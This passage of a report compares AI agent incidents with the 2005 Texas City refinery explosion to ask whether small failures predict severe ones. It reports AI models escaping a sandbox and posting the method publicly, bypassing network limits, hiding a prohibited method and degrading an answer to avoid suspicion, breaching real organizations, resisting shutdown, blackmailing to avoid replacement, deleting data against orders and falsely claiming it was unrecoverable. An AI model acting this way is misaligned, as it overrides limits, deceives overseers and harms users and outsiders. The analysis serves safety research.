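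A researcher asked an early version of Mythos Preview to stop a particular evaluation on a shared server. The model also took down all similar evaluations, including other people's, despite specific warnings to be careful. It could not have done this if it had only had permission to stop the researcher's own job. If the researcher had instead left the permissions alone and approved each command, they might have caught the mistake.

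Because Mythos Preview seemed so reliable, Anthropic's staff used it widely, often with more access and less human involvement than earlier models had. The company saw more incidents than before, although the model did better on tests of recklessness. It attributes the increase mainly to the wider use, and to a lesser extent to somewhat worse behaviour by early versions. This explanation is plausible, but it would take an experiment that varied access and checking separately to show how much each contributed.

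### Warnings before the wider release

Small failures did come first in this case, and Anthropic noticed them. In about 0.05% of training episodes, the model tried to get around network restrictions to download data that would shorten its task, and in about 0.01% it succeeded. In every case Anthropic observed, the model used the access only to complete the task.

A more alarming case followed in a behavioural test. A simulated user told an early version of the model to escape from a secured computer and send a message to the researcher in charge. The model got out by the same technique it had used in training, and the researcher received an unexpected email. Without being asked, the model then posted details of its method on several obscure but public websites. The secured computer was separate from the one running the model, so the model had not escaped Anthropic's control altogether.

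Anthropic had seen the behaviour in training and been somewhat concerned, but it wasn't clear how the behaviour would carry over to real use. The company says it did not know how risky these early versions were when it first let staff use them. So r can be low even when people see a failure, if they can't tell what it is a warning of.

Anthropic added a new safeguard for Mythos Preview, holding it back from internal coding tools for 24 hours while a team tested it, but this didn't help much. The team found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals, and the worst behaviour appeared only later, during monitored use. Anthropic gives several reasons: the behaviour was rare, very long sessions were hard for the automated tester to fake, the few people with access couldn't match the variety of real work, and the short deadline encouraged the team to look for the most blatant failures.

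Internal use then produced a few dozen significant incidents, nearly all with early versions. Anthropic changed the training several times in response. It reports that the final model still takes reckless shortcuts when little is at stake, but that the company has not seen the same severe misbehaviour. Iterative correction worked roughly as it should here, on a small scale and before many people outside Anthropic had used the model. It depended on real use to expose the problem, as it did with OpenAI's model for long tasks.

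Some of the incidents involved concealment. In one, the model came across the exact answer to an estimation problem by a method its instructions prohibited. It did not disclose this and reasoned that its final answer should not be too accurate. In several such episodes, the model showed internal activity associated with concealment and avoiding suspicion. The monitoring system found clear cover-ups in fewer than one in a million transcripts from Anthropic's coding tool, and none by the final model. Those figures include only the attempts the monitor caught, so they are of little use for estimating how many succeeded.

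A later correction seems to have addressed a cause of misbehaviour. Andon Labs, an outside testing company, has models run a simulated vending-machine business, and Opus 4.7 behaved badly in it. Anthropic traced dishonesty and other misbehaviour in that model partly to training in business skills and in dealing with hostile agents. It removed this training for Opus 4.8, which did not misbehave in the same ways. But Opus 4.8 also made less money, because it fell for more scams and negotiated worse deals. A developer under commercial pressure might not always accept that trade-off.

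### The breaches of July 2026

Anthropic's case for trusting Mythos Preview rested partly on the good record of earlier models. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), a companion to the system card, argues that if those models had had dangerous goals, they could not have hidden them through heavy use, and people would have seen warning signs. Nobody did, which suggests that Anthropic's way of making models tends not to produce such goals.

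This argument resembles Garfinkel's case for optimism, and it is weaker when a new model is much more capable than the last. Anthropic acknowledged that the step from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview was larger than those between previous releases, and it gave the argument less weight than before. It rated the overall risk "very low, but higher than for previous models", and kept that rating for Opus 4.8.

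On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organizations during tests of their hacking ability. Anadolu Agency, in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026), reported that the models were Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model, and that Anthropic had misconfigured the tests. A malicious software package from Mythos 5 ran on 15 systems. The breaches harmed outsiders, so they count as severe failures under the earlier definition, though far more serious ones are easy to imagine.

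Lebanon24 reports about one incident in 23,500 evaluation runs, but this figure is weakly sourced and gives only a rough idea of scale. At that rate, 2,600 sessions, the number in the Opus 4.8 audit, would have about a 90% chance of including no such incident. The rate would also apply only to hacking tests with these set-up faults, not to ordinary use.

The evaluations dated back to April, so the earliest breach could have gone unnoticed for almost four months. That is an upper limit, because Anthropic must have found the breaches before it announced them. A proper estimate of r would require knowing when someone noticed each incident. Anthropic can be slow to notice incidents, as it was with the false police tip mentioned earlier.

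It is harder to say whether the small failures inside Anthropic shared a cause with these breaches. Misconfiguring a test is a human mistake, and a model told to attack a practice target may not realise it has reached a real one. If the models didn't realise this, better-behaved models might have done the same, and the reckless shortcuts of the spring would have been poor warnings. But if the models carried on after seeing signs that the targets were real, they were overstepping a limit to finish a task, much as early versions of Mythos Preview had done.

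Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 raises the company's estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after the breaches. The *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, published three weeks later, keeps the new rating. Test results alone had not led Anthropic to make this change, even though it had known since April that its tests missed rare behaviour in long sessions.

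Milder failures have also continued. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes cases in which Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, or accessed data that should have required a token or payment. In the mildest group, it used link-shortening services to get around limits on a web-fetching tool. Some cases involved US government websites. Anthropic says the known cases had minimal real-world effects and were much less serious than the breaches.

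Several of these look like smaller versions of the same tendency to treat a restriction as an obstacle to the task. Using a link shortener does almost no harm, so it is the kind of warning a developer would most want. But Anthropic published these cases ten weeks after it disclosed the breaches, so other developers and regulators could not have used them as warnings beforehand.

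## The Texas City refinery: a falling injury rate before an explosion

Safety specialists have argued for most of a century about whether small accidents predict large ones. Herbert William Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company, gave the best-known answer in his 1931 book *Industrial Accident Prevention*. Safety+Health's *Examining the foundation* summarises his figures as 300 accidents with no injury and 29 with minor injuries for every one with a major injury. Safety managers usually draw this ratio as a triangle or pyramid with the harmless accidents at the base. Rebbitt (2014) writes in *Pyramid Power* that the image has attained "cult-like status" in the field.

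Many companies inferred that reducing the accidents at the base of the pyramid would also reduce those at the top. In the earlier model's terms, they assumed that p and q would fall together. This assumption is reasonable for accidents of one kind. If 330 people trip on the same loose stair and one breaks a hip, fixing the stair prevents both the stumbles and the broken hip. The assumption is much less reasonable for all the accidents on a site taken together.

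Suppose a refinery has 100 injuries a year, 95 from slips, falls and cuts and five from leaks of hot or flammable liquid. The company buys better boots and gloves, which prevent 80 of the 95. It also cuts maintenance, and injuries from leaks double to ten. Total injuries fall from 100 to 25, even though an explosion has probably become more likely. Something close to this happened at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas.

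### The explosion of 23 March 2005

According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007), operators were restarting a 170-foot tower that separated light hydrocarbons from heavy ones after a month of maintenance. They pumped liquid in for more than three hours with the outlet valve closed. The level gauge covered only a five-foot span near the bottom of the tower, and it was wrongly calibrated. About 16 minutes before the explosion, it showed 7.9 feet of liquid when the real level was 158 feet, and its reading had been falling all morning. A separate high-level alarm failed to sound, and the sight glass for checking the level by eye was too dirty to read.

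The liquid spilled into a pipe at the top of the tower, and its weight forced open three relief valves far below. The valves discharged for six minutes into a blowdown drum, a vessel meant to catch emergency releases. The drum dated from a 1950s design and vented straight into the air through a tall stack, whereas a safer system would have burned off the vapour in a flare. The drum overflowed, and liquid shot out of the stack and formed a flammable cloud, which an idling pickup truck probably ignited. The explosion killed 15 contractors working in and around temporary trailers, some as close as 121 feet to the drum, and injured another 180 people.

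### What managers concluded from the injury rate

The refinery's main safety figure was its recordable injury rate, the number of injuries and illnesses per 100 full-time workers per year. In July 2004, site managers told the head of BP's refining and marketing business that the rate was the "best ever". Three workers died at the site that year. The official US rate leaves out deaths, and BP's version counted a death the same as any other injury.

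The injury rate was also the only safety measure in the site's bonus plan in 2003 and 2004. Much of the site's safety effort went into watching how people worked, and staff reported 48,000 such observations in 2004. The observation programme didn't typically examine safety systems or managers' decisions.

Six days before the explosion, the head of the refinery told supervisors that the year's safety performance so far "may be the best ever". A BP vice president responsible for refining safety said that executives in London had considered intervening further at Texas City but had not done so because the injury rate had improved.

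The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which enforces US workplace safety law, relied on similar figures and concentrated its inspections on workplaces with high injury rates. It made only one planned inspection of how Texas City managed explosion risks, in 1998.

At the urging of the Chemical Safety Board, BP appointed an independent inquiry, the BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), usually called the Baker Panel after its chairman, former Secretary of State James Baker. The panel distinguished personal safety, which concerns accidents such as falls, from process safety, the prevention of fires, explosions and chemical releases. In a statement reported by CBS News, the panel said that BP had greatly improved its injury rates but had "mistakenly interpreted" them as a sign of acceptable process safety.

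The injury rate may have fallen partly because some injuries went unreported. A site plan written eight days before the explosion listed, among its main risks, that people were not reporting all incidents because they feared the consequences. Leaving injuries unreported also helps people earn a bonus if it depends on a low count. The published figures don't show how much underreporting lowered the rate.

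### The small failures that shared a cause

The explosion followed from broken instruments, poor training, an obsolete drum and badly placed trailers, so better boots and more careful workers would not have prevented it. The injury rate and the explosion were partly related, because operators had been working 12-hour shifts for 29 or more days in a row, and fatigue causes both falls and misjudgements at a control board. But the share of injuries with a relevant cause (c in the earlier model) must have been small.

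Other figures were much more closely related, and the refinery already had them.

| What the refinery could measure | Result before the explosion | What managers did with it |
|---|---|---|
| Recordable injuries | "Best ever" rate in July 2004 | Used it for bonuses and as evidence of safety |
| Leaks and other losses of containment | Rose from 399 to 607 a year between 2002 and 2004 | Tracked it but did not manage by it |
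| Process-safety tasks completed | Fell from 95% in 2002 to 79% in 2004 | Dropped it from the bonus formula in 2003 |
| Start-ups with liquid above the gauge's range | 15 of 19 in five years, counting the fatal one | Did not review the computer records |
| Serious releases from the blowdown stack | Eight from 1994 to 2004 | Investigated three at most |

The eight releases were near misses. In six of them, a flammable cloud formed at or near ground level but did not ignite. The earliest, in February 1994, closely resembled the later disaster. Another tower in the same unit overfilled while a faulty gauge misled the operators, relief valves opened, and vapour poured from the same blowdown system. Operators shut the unit down and sprayed water until the release stopped. In different chapters, the U.S. Chemical Safety Board puts the number of releases that the refinery's owners investigated at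 none, two and three. By any of these counts, the owners did not investigate most of them.

The start-up records show a different kind of small failure. Operators regularly overfilled the tower because they knew that too low a level could damage a furnace, and nobody had taught them the danger of overfilling. Only one of the 19 start-ups stayed within the limits for both level and pressure. Managers treated none of the earlier 18 as abnormal, an example of how people come to accept anomalies that do no harm, which a later section discusses. BP's software for recording when equipment went outside its limits had no upper limit for this tower's level, and nobody had switched on its reports to managers.

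The start-up records were not enough to predict the explosion. A manager who had read them all would have seen the tower go outside its limits 17 times without a disaster, and might well have concluded that the practice was safe. But fixing the problem didn't require predicting the date. An automatic cut-off would have stopped the pumps when the liquid in the tower got too high, and a flare would have burned the vapour. In 2002, engineers proposed connecting the system to a flare, but BP chose a cheaper option.

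People at the refinery also had a general sense of danger. A study in 2002 warned of a potential major accident, citing more than 80 hydrocarbon releases in two years. Consultants who surveyed 1,080 employees in late 2004 found an "exceptional degree of fear of catastrophic incidents", and workers told them that managers worried too much about seat belts. The plan that admitted to unreported incidents also warned that someone would probably be killed at the refinery in the next 12 to 18 months. Few of those who controlled the money acted on these concerns. BP's refining executives asked for another 25% budget cut for 2005, and the head of the refinery negotiated back less than half of it.

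Texas City therefore doesn't fit the simple version of the worry, in which small failures disappear and leave people without warning. The injuries that became rarer carried little information about explosions, while leaks, which carried a good deal, became more common. Eliminating every twisted ankle would have removed almost no warning of an explosion, provided that nobody took the lack of injuries as evidence that the pipes were sound. As with the wholesaler's misdirected catalogues, a fall in reported leaks would have been good news only if the refinery had repaired their cause rather than punished people for reporting them.

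BP was slow to correct its safety problems after the explosion. The Texas City refinery had two more serious accidents within five months, one causing a reported $30 million of damage. That December, operators at BP's refinery in Whiting, Indiana, overfilled another tower during a start-up, again with a failed gauge and a closed outlet. The Baker Panel found significant process-safety problems at all five of BP's US refineries. By 2025, the U.S. Chemical Safety Board had successfully closed 25 of its 26 recommendations, according to AIHA's *On 20th Anniversary of Fatal Refinery Disaster, CSB Reflects on Lessons Learned* (2025). But the Board's *Investigation Digest* (2025) connects Texas City with a later fatal fire at the BP-Husky refinery in Toledo, Ohio.

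### Testing the pyramid

We can't tell from one refinery whether small accidents predict large ones elsewhere. The largest test described here is Yorio and Moore's *Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle*. They used US government records on more than 25,000 mining sites from 2000 to 2012 to check whether a mine's less severe accidents in one year were associated with a death there the next year. They sorted accidents into deaths, permanent disabilities, injuries that led to lost working days, other reportable injuries, and reportable events that injured nobody.

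Mines with more lesser accidents were more likely to have a death the following year, and the association was weaker for less severe accidents. This roughly fits the pyramid, although its shape depended on how the researchers graded severity. So small accidents can be useful warnings.

There are two reasons not to read this as support for BP's managers. First, the association doesn't establish that any particular pair of accidents shares a cause. A badly run mine may have more accidents of every kind, in which case handing out gloves would reduce minor injuries without making a roof collapse less likely. Second, the events that mines must report to the government include unplanned roof falls, floods, gas ignitions, long-burning fires and failures of hoisting equipment. Even when these hurt nobody, they are much more like a cloud of vapour from a blowdown stack than a twisted ankle, so the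 bottom layer of this pyramid consists largely of accidents that could have killed someone.

Studies that look at causes directly have given mixed results. Yorio and Moore cite work by Saloniemi and Oksanen that found different causes behind accidents of different severity, and work by Wright and van der Schaaf that found consistent ones. The latter study covered incidents on British railways, where only three of 21 types of cause differed significantly in frequency between near misses, damage and injuries. This is good evidence for a shared cause on those railways, but it gives no reason to expect one in a refinery, where the hazards range from stairs to a thousand tons of hot liquid. The safety consultant Fred Manuele disagrees with Heinrich and argues that deaths and severe injuries often occur without lesser events that give warning of them.

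Another approach is to sort accidents by the energy involved. Matthew Hallowell and colleagues, in *Energy-Based Safety Risk Assessment* (2017), estimated the energy behind several hundred injuries and found that more energy predicted worse harm. This suggests a filter that would group a hammer that falls from a scaffold and misses everyone with the fatal accidents, even though it is recorded as "no injury", and would exclude a paper cut. A white paper from the Campbell Institute, summarised in Wolters Kluwer's *classify a near miss on its potential for serious injury or fatality*, similarly argues that only some near misses have the precursors of serious injury. Such a filter removes most of the base of the pyramid, which makes the total smaller and c larger.

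### Amalberti's argument about very safe systems

René Amalberti's *The Paradoxes of Almost Totally Safe Transportation Systems* (2001) argues that incident reports become less useful for predicting disasters once a system has fixed its obvious hazards. Amalberti, a French physician who studied human error in aviation, was writing about "ultra-safe" systems such as scheduled airlines, which have about one disaster per million events or fewer. In his account, the reports become less useful because the remaining accidents usually happen without any serious breakdown or error. Several factors combine, none of which could cause even a serious incident alone. He also thought that trying to eliminate every remaining error could make such systems less safe.

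Suppose an airliner crashes only if three minor faults coincide, and each is present on one flight in 100, independently of the others. About one flight in a million then crashes. For each crash, about 29,400 flights have exactly one of the faults and about 300 have two. But if engineers track 1,000 kinds of minor fault, there are about 166 million possible combinations of three, and a report of a single fault doesn't show which combination is the dangerous one.

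Here the warnings are plentiful but people can't interpret them, which is a different problem from warnings vanishing. If engineers made each of the three faults ten times rarer, crashes would become a thousand times rarer, and the number of single-fault flights per crash would rise to about three million. Improving every safeguard in a system with several independent ones can therefore increase the number of small failures before each disaster.

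That example assumes independence, and Texas City shows how that assumption can fail. On the day of the explosion, none of the instruments that indicated the tower's level worked properly. If they had failed independently, that would have been an extraordinary coincidence, but years of poor maintenance had affected them all. Managers already knew about the faulty gauge and sight glass, and let the start-up go ahead. In such a system, one broken gauge is evidence about the others, and incident reports keep much of their value.

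The Center for Chemical Process Safety, an industry body, is more optimistic than Amalberti. In guidance cited by the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, it says that almost all serious accidents follow earlier warning signs such as near misses. The two positions mostly concern different systems, and Texas City, with 23 deaths in the 30 years before the disaster, was far from ultra-safe. The guidance also has a hindsight problem, because investigators who start from an accident can nearly always find an earlier event that resembles it, and they seldom examine sites where the same thing happened without a disaster.

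It is more useful to stop depending on incidents. Process safety specialists distinguish lagging indicators, such as leaks and near misses, from leading indicators, such as the share of instruments that staff have tested on time. A company can collect leading indicators even if nothing has gone wrong for years, so they remain available as a system improves. But someone must work out in advance which safeguards matter, and Amalberti's unexpected combinations may involve none of them.

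They are also easy to falsify. Texas City's managers certified the tower's start-up procedure as accurate every year, though it did not match what operators did. One record listed a programme of emergency drills, but auditors could find no evidence of it. Another put the share of operators given an annual appraisal at 100%, while the auditors' figure for the unit that exploded was 25%.

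## The shutdown-resistance experiments: confusion or a misdirected goal

Anyone at Texas City could tell a twisted ankle from a leak, but an AI agent's failures are harder to sort because misunderstanding the task and pursuing the wrong aim can produce the same error message. A more capable agent would probably stop misunderstanding the task, but it might pursue the wrong aim more effectively.

### How lack of skill hides a wrong aim

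Suppose the bicycle wholesaler tells its agent to keep shipping costs down, and training has left the agent with the aim of getting a low bill by any means. The agent ships 10,000 parcels a month and tries to declare 100 of them lighter than they are. It is bad at filling in the carrier's form, so the carrier's website rejects 90 of the 100 false declarations. Office staff correct the 90 form errors and conclude that the agent needs to get better at forms. A more capable successor has the same aim and also makes 100 false declarations a month, but the website rejects only five. Form errors have fallen by 94%, while accepted false declarations have risen from ten to 95.

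In the earlier model's terms, let a be the chance that the agent attempts this on a given task and s the chance that an attempt succeeds. The chance of a visible failure, p, is a × (1 − s), and the chance of the harm, q, is a × s. The number of warnings per harmful act is therefore (1 − s)/s. As s rises from 10% to 95%, this falls from nine warnings for each harmful act to one warning for every 19. If a stays the same, q rises by exactly as much as p falls, because the attempts that no longer fail now cause harm.

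A clumsy agent's mistakes can also reveal that it has the wrong goal, as they did with the agent that deleted complaints. Every rejected form has a false weight on it, and a clerk who checked a few against the scales would find that the errors all saved money. The clerk has 90 chances a month to notice this with the weak agent and five with the capable one. So the weak agent's failures are much better warnings if the office looks at what the agent was trying to do than if it only records whether the form went through.

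### Thirteen models and a shutdown script

Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, a group that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, looked for attempts of this kind in more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, calls their study the most comprehensive assessment of shutdown resistance. The researchers gave each model a series of maths problems and a command for requesting the next one. Partway through, a message told the model that its next request would run a script that shut it down. The researchers counted the model as resisting if it still answered later problems.

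OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, the three most capable models in the study, resisted between 88% and 95% of the time. Thorstad doesn't find this surprising, since the researchers had told the models to complete a task and given them no reason to think that the shutdown was more than an interruption. When the researchers then added an instruction to comply with shutdown, resistance fell to 2% in o3 and 0% in GPT-5, but only to 72% in Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted 67% of the time when told to comply even at the expense of its task. Its resistance fell to 2% when it was told that complying took priority over any other instruction.

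Thorstad gives four reasons why these results are weak evidence that future systems would resist shutdown in a catastrophe. The task involved no significant harm, it was a single task in a single study, the problem was largely with Grok 4, and clearer instructions can weaken the effect. These are good reasons to doubt that conclusion, but a result only has to reveal a defect that could also cause something worse to count as a warning, and a harmless test is the best place to find one.

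The most capable models resisted most, and it is hard to know why. They may have been more determined to finish the task. But getting around a shutdown script also takes some skill, and a weaker model might comply only because it doesn't see an alternative. If so, some of the low rates among the other models, like the wholesaler's rejected forms, reflect skill more than aims.

### Tests that separate a mistake from misalignment

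Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) calls a harmful output a mistake if the AI system did not know that the output would have harmful consequences the developer didn't intend. Misalignment occurs when the system knowingly causes harm against the developer's intent. The paper uses "know" very broadly, to cover anything in the system or its training that could in principle predict the output, even if the system can't put it into words.

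In one of their examples of a mistake, an AI tells a joke about death to a user without knowing that the user is at a funeral. In the shipping example, an agent that declares the wrong weight because the scales are broken makes a mistake, while an agent that reads the scales correctly but declares a lower weight is misaligned.

Shah and colleagues attribute mistakes to a lack of capability or information, so they expect more capable systems to make fewer. They also think that a mistake alone is unlikely to cause severe harm, except in settings such as military use or the development of dangerous new technologies. By severe harm they mean harm to humanity as a whole, a much higher threshold than this report uses. Still, if they are right, most everyday mistakes have little to do with the worst failures.

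The definitions imply three tests for any suspicious behaviour.

| What the tester changes | What happens if it is a mistake | What happens if it serves a misdirected goal |
|---|---|---|
| Makes the instruction clearer | It stops, if missing information was the cause | It continues, unless the agent ranks the instruction above the goal |
| Changes what the agent stands to gain | It continues much as before | It stops when there is nothing to gain and grows when there is more |
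| Uses a more capable agent | It becomes rarer | It succeeds more often or becomes harder to see |

A concealing agent of the kind Carlsmith describes could pass all three, so they work best on agents that don't yet hide their aims.

### Google DeepMind's re-examination

Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025), in *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity*, in effect ran the first two tests. They work on a Google DeepMind team that studies how models arrive at their outputs. They rebuilt the experiment from transcripts that Palisade had released and ran each version 1,000 times on Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google's own model. They counted a model as compliant only if it immediately requested the next problem, so a model failed if it first looked around its environment or tried to hand in its answers early. Palisade counted only successful sabotage as a failure.

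With no advance instruction about shutdown, Gemini complied 7% of the time. Compliance rose to 84% when the user's message warned that a shutdown might come and said Gemini must allow it. It rose to 100% when the message made clear that allowing shutdown took priority over all other instructions and that complying meant requesting the next problem.

Gemini's written reasoning supports the view that it was confused about its priorities. Whenever it failed to comply after a warning, its reasoning mentioned a need to finish the task or avoid losing progress. The reasoning also raised the possibility that the shutdown notice was part of the real challenge, in 33% of the non-compliant runs in the original version and 89% of the much smaller number in the version with a warning. One comment defending the post compares the situation to an escape room where a voice announces that taking the key will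 end the game, and a player assumes this is part of the puzzle.

To test for a survival drive, the team told Gemini that it would be wiped and replaced by a newer model. It still complied every time. It also complied every time when they restored the original instructions but asked for the shutdown only after it had submitted its answers. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time in 500 runs of each version. Rajamanoharan and Nanda conclude that the original behaviour is better evidence of accident risk, in which neither the user nor the model intends the harm, than of a model with its own agenda.

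These results count heavily against a strong survival drive in the models tested. But the behaviour had a purpose, because it disappeared when the models had nothing to gain from it. The models were pursuing a goal the user had given them, and they broke a limit that the user had not clearly prioritised over that goal.

The evidence also has gaps. The team did not test Grok 4, the model that resisted shutdown most in Palisade's study, so the results don't explain its behaviour. The team revised its instructions after studying Gemini's failures, although the revised instructions then worked on the two OpenAI models. A model that complies in all 1,000 runs could still have a true failure rate of up to about three in 1,000. The team doesn't claim that its instructions would work in other settings.

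### Palisade's answer and the remaining dispute

Palisade also tried clearer wording and, according to Futurism's *Go Out Swinging*, found that removing the ambiguity reduces resistance but "often does not eliminate it". Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted* reports that Grok 4's resistance rose from 93% to 97% under stricter instructions. Palisade listed survival behaviour and ambiguous instructions as possible explanations, but said that these "can't be the whole explanation". Rajamanoharan and Nanda tried Palisade's clearer prompts in their own version of the experiment and found them less effective than the prompts they had written themselves, so at least part of the disagreement comes from wording.

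The 97% is hard to reconcile with the 2% that Thorstad gives for Grok 4 under nearly the same wording. The figures probably differ because Palisade put the instruction sometimes in the user's message and sometimes in the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's first message. If so, moving the instruction changed Grok 4's behaviour almost completely, which neither a fixed drive to survive nor reliable obedience would explain.

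Later work hasn't settled the matter. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) reports that when a Google DeepMind team removed language stressing the importance of the model's goal, the risk of sabotage for self-preservation fell to almost nothing. The team said businesses almost never use such language in their prompts. But a group from Berkeley and Santa Cruz told Fortune that its own prompts contained no such language, and in 99.7% of its trials Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown mechanism of another AI after friendly interactions with it. Protecting another system is a different behaviour from self-preservation, but an instruction to finish a task can't easily explain it.

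A commenter on Rajamanoharan and Nanda's post cited another awkward result from an Anthropic experiment set in a fictional company. Most of the models used blackmail to avoid replacement, even when they had no explicit goal and the replacement had the same priorities. Anthropic could not tell how much of this came from a desire for self-preservation, bad reasoning or suspicion of the set-up.

The comments on the post also show why the two sides draw different lessons from the same numbers. One commenter argued that people have worried for years about reasoning of the form "being shut down would stop me from finishing, so I should prevent it", whether or not the model values its own survival. An explicit instruction can override that reasoning in one case, the commenter said, but developers can't write one for every undesirable way to complete a task. A defender of the post replied that a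 model that takes its goals from its instructions is much safer than one with a goal that persists across tasks, because developers could simply tell the first kind which limits come before everything else.

Another commenter then asked whether a general instruction, such as telling the model that its real goal is to obey the user's intent, would stop the resistance. The defender conceded that it wouldn't, because the model doesn't know what the user intends in such a strange situation. This concession supports the first commenter's point. BlueDot's *Shutdown resistance revisited*, a small replication, identifies the next experiment, which is to keep the clarified instructions, put the model under more pressure and see whether the resistance returns.

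The harmless interference in Palisade's experiment may share a cause with severe failures even if Google DeepMind's explanation is entirely correct, so the dispute over survival drives matters less for the question of warnings than it might seem. A model that puts its task before a limit when nobody has said which takes priority could do great harm once it has wide permissions. A later section covers whether something similar led agents to break into Hugging Face in July 2026. A developer who responds by adding one sentence about shutdown mainly removes the symptom, and the agent may still override other limits whose priority nobody specified.

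### Consistent errors and random ones

Another way to separate confusion from a wrong aim is to run the same task many times. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026), a study from an Anthropic research programme, starts from a standard formula in statistics.

Error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers scatter around that average. Suppose a parcel weighs 10 kg. An agent that declares 7 kg every time has a bias of −3 kg and no variance. An agent that declares 7 kg half the time and 13 kg the other half has no bias and a variance of 9. Both have an average squared error of 9, but only the first saves the wholesaler money on average.

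The study's main measure, error-incoherence, is variance divided by total error. It is 0 for the first agent and 1 for the second. Hägele and colleagues compare high-bias failures to misalignment and high-variance failures to industrial accidents.

The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family of models, usually with at least 30 attempts per question. The tasks included multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, real software repairs scored by automated tests, and questions about safety-related attitudes. For the multiple-choice questions, they used a version of the formula that compares probabilities, and other versions gave similar results. They also trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the minimum of a mathematical function.

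The longer the models reasoned or acted, the more of their error came from variance. Even among attempts at the same question, longer ones were less consistent than shorter ones, though about equally accurate. Larger Qwen3 models were more consistent than smaller ones on easy questions, but equally or less consistent on the hardest ones, though that trend was noisy. In the imitation task, bias fell faster than variance as model size increased, which suggests that the models learned the right objective sooner than they learned to pursue it consistently.

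If severe failures on long tasks are mostly random too, today's blunders predict them fairly well. The same unreliability would cause both, so reducing it would make both rarer. In a blog summary, Hägele and colleagues wrote that as tasks get harder and reasoning gets longer, incoherence increasingly outweighs systematic misalignment as a cause of failure.

In the LessWrong post *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, RobertM argues that larger models were at least as consistent as smaller ones in most of the experiments. He also objects to the word "incoherence", since a model that is almost never wrong could still get a very high incoherence score if its few errors were random. He adds that a small model may be consistently wrong because it lacks the ability to do better, which isn't evidence about its aims. A reply that seems to come from the research team accepted that the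 term was confusing and that some of the writing overstated the implications, especially for superintelligence.

*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* questions the stronger result, which concerns length of reasoning. For many questions, a short argument may plausibly support only one or two of the answers, while longer arguments can support more. Answers from longer attempts would then vary more because of the questions, regardless of the model. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* accepts the finding but argues that the measure groups together failures with different causes and fixes. This matters here because two failures that both look random need not share a cause.

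The most important limitation, which Hägele and colleagues acknowledge, is that their experiments offered little chance to observe a badly specified goal, because they believe the goals in their tasks were well specified. They worry that where training does reward the wrong thing, the resulting bias would come to dominate as capability grows. Suppose an agent's variance is 0.09 and its squared bias is 0.01, so that 90% of its error is random. If better training cuts the variance a hundredfold and leaves the bias alone, total error falls by 89%, and 92% of what remains is consistent pursuit of the wrong thing, which the developer could not have detected from the random errors that disappeared.

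The measure also makes any act that is rare in a given situation look like an accident, whatever produces it, as the shutdown results show. If each run is scored 1 when the model interferes and 0 when it complies, and the model interferes in a fraction f of runs, the average error is f, the squared bias is f², and the share of error due to variance is 1 − f. Grok 4's resistance would then be 28% incoherent when it resisted in 72% of runs and 98% incoherent when it resisted in 2%, although the only change was a stronger instruction. An agent that cheats every time in one situation out of 1,000 would score as consistent in that situation, but only if a tester had thought to include it.

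## Deleted databases and emptied inboxes: what was learned from ordinary agent failures

If everyday failures become rarer, developers lose only what they would have learned from them. Deletions are a good test of how much developers learn, because a missing database is hard to overlook and its owner usually wants to know what happened. Agents wrongly deleted data in at least four publicly reported cases between July 2025 and April 2026, so the later cases give some idea of whether anyone had learned from the earlier ones.

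### Replit and the code freeze

Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, spent nine days in July 2025 building an app around a database of business contacts. He used Replit, a service whose agent writes and runs code from plain-language requests. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025) reports that he had told the agent not to change any code without permission. He had also declared a code freeze, a period when nobody is supposed to change anything. But the agent could still run commands on the live database, and it deleted the database on the ninth day. According to SFist (2025), the agent then made up reports and user data and claimed that recovery was impossible.

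That claim was false. Replit recovered the data, according to *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*. The Stack points out that the company's documentation already described a feature for rolling back database changes, but Lemkin seems to have believed the agent. If he had given up on the data, the false statement would have done more lasting harm than the deletion.

Tom's Hardware describes smaller failures in the days before the deletion, including unrequested changes, overwritten code and invented data. Lemkin also complained that the agent kept ignoring code freezes. These failures shared a cause with the deletion, since the freeze was evidently only a request to the agent and did not lock anything. Lemkin noticed them but was still fairly positive about the product at the end of the eighth day.

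Nolan (2025) reported in *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company’s database* that Replit's chief executive responded within days. The company's repairs included separating databases and making rollback safer, according to Geeks Around Globe's *Replit AI Agent Deleted a Company’s Live Database*, though this is a weak source for the details.

### Summer Yue's inbox

OpenClaw is an open-source agent that people can run on their own computers and connect to their accounts. In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, asked it to suggest what to archive or delete from her main inbox. Her instruction ended "don't action until I tell you to" (TechBriefly, 2026). The agent deleted more than 200 emails. It ignored the orders to stop that she sent from her phone (Il Foglio, *How AI agents end up running amok (humans are to blame)*, 2026), and she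 had to run to her computer to shut it down.

Yue attributed the failure to context compaction, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so software that runs an agent for a long time summarises the earlier part of the session to make room. Her main inbox was apparently large enough to trigger this, and she thought it had made the agent lose the instruction to wait.

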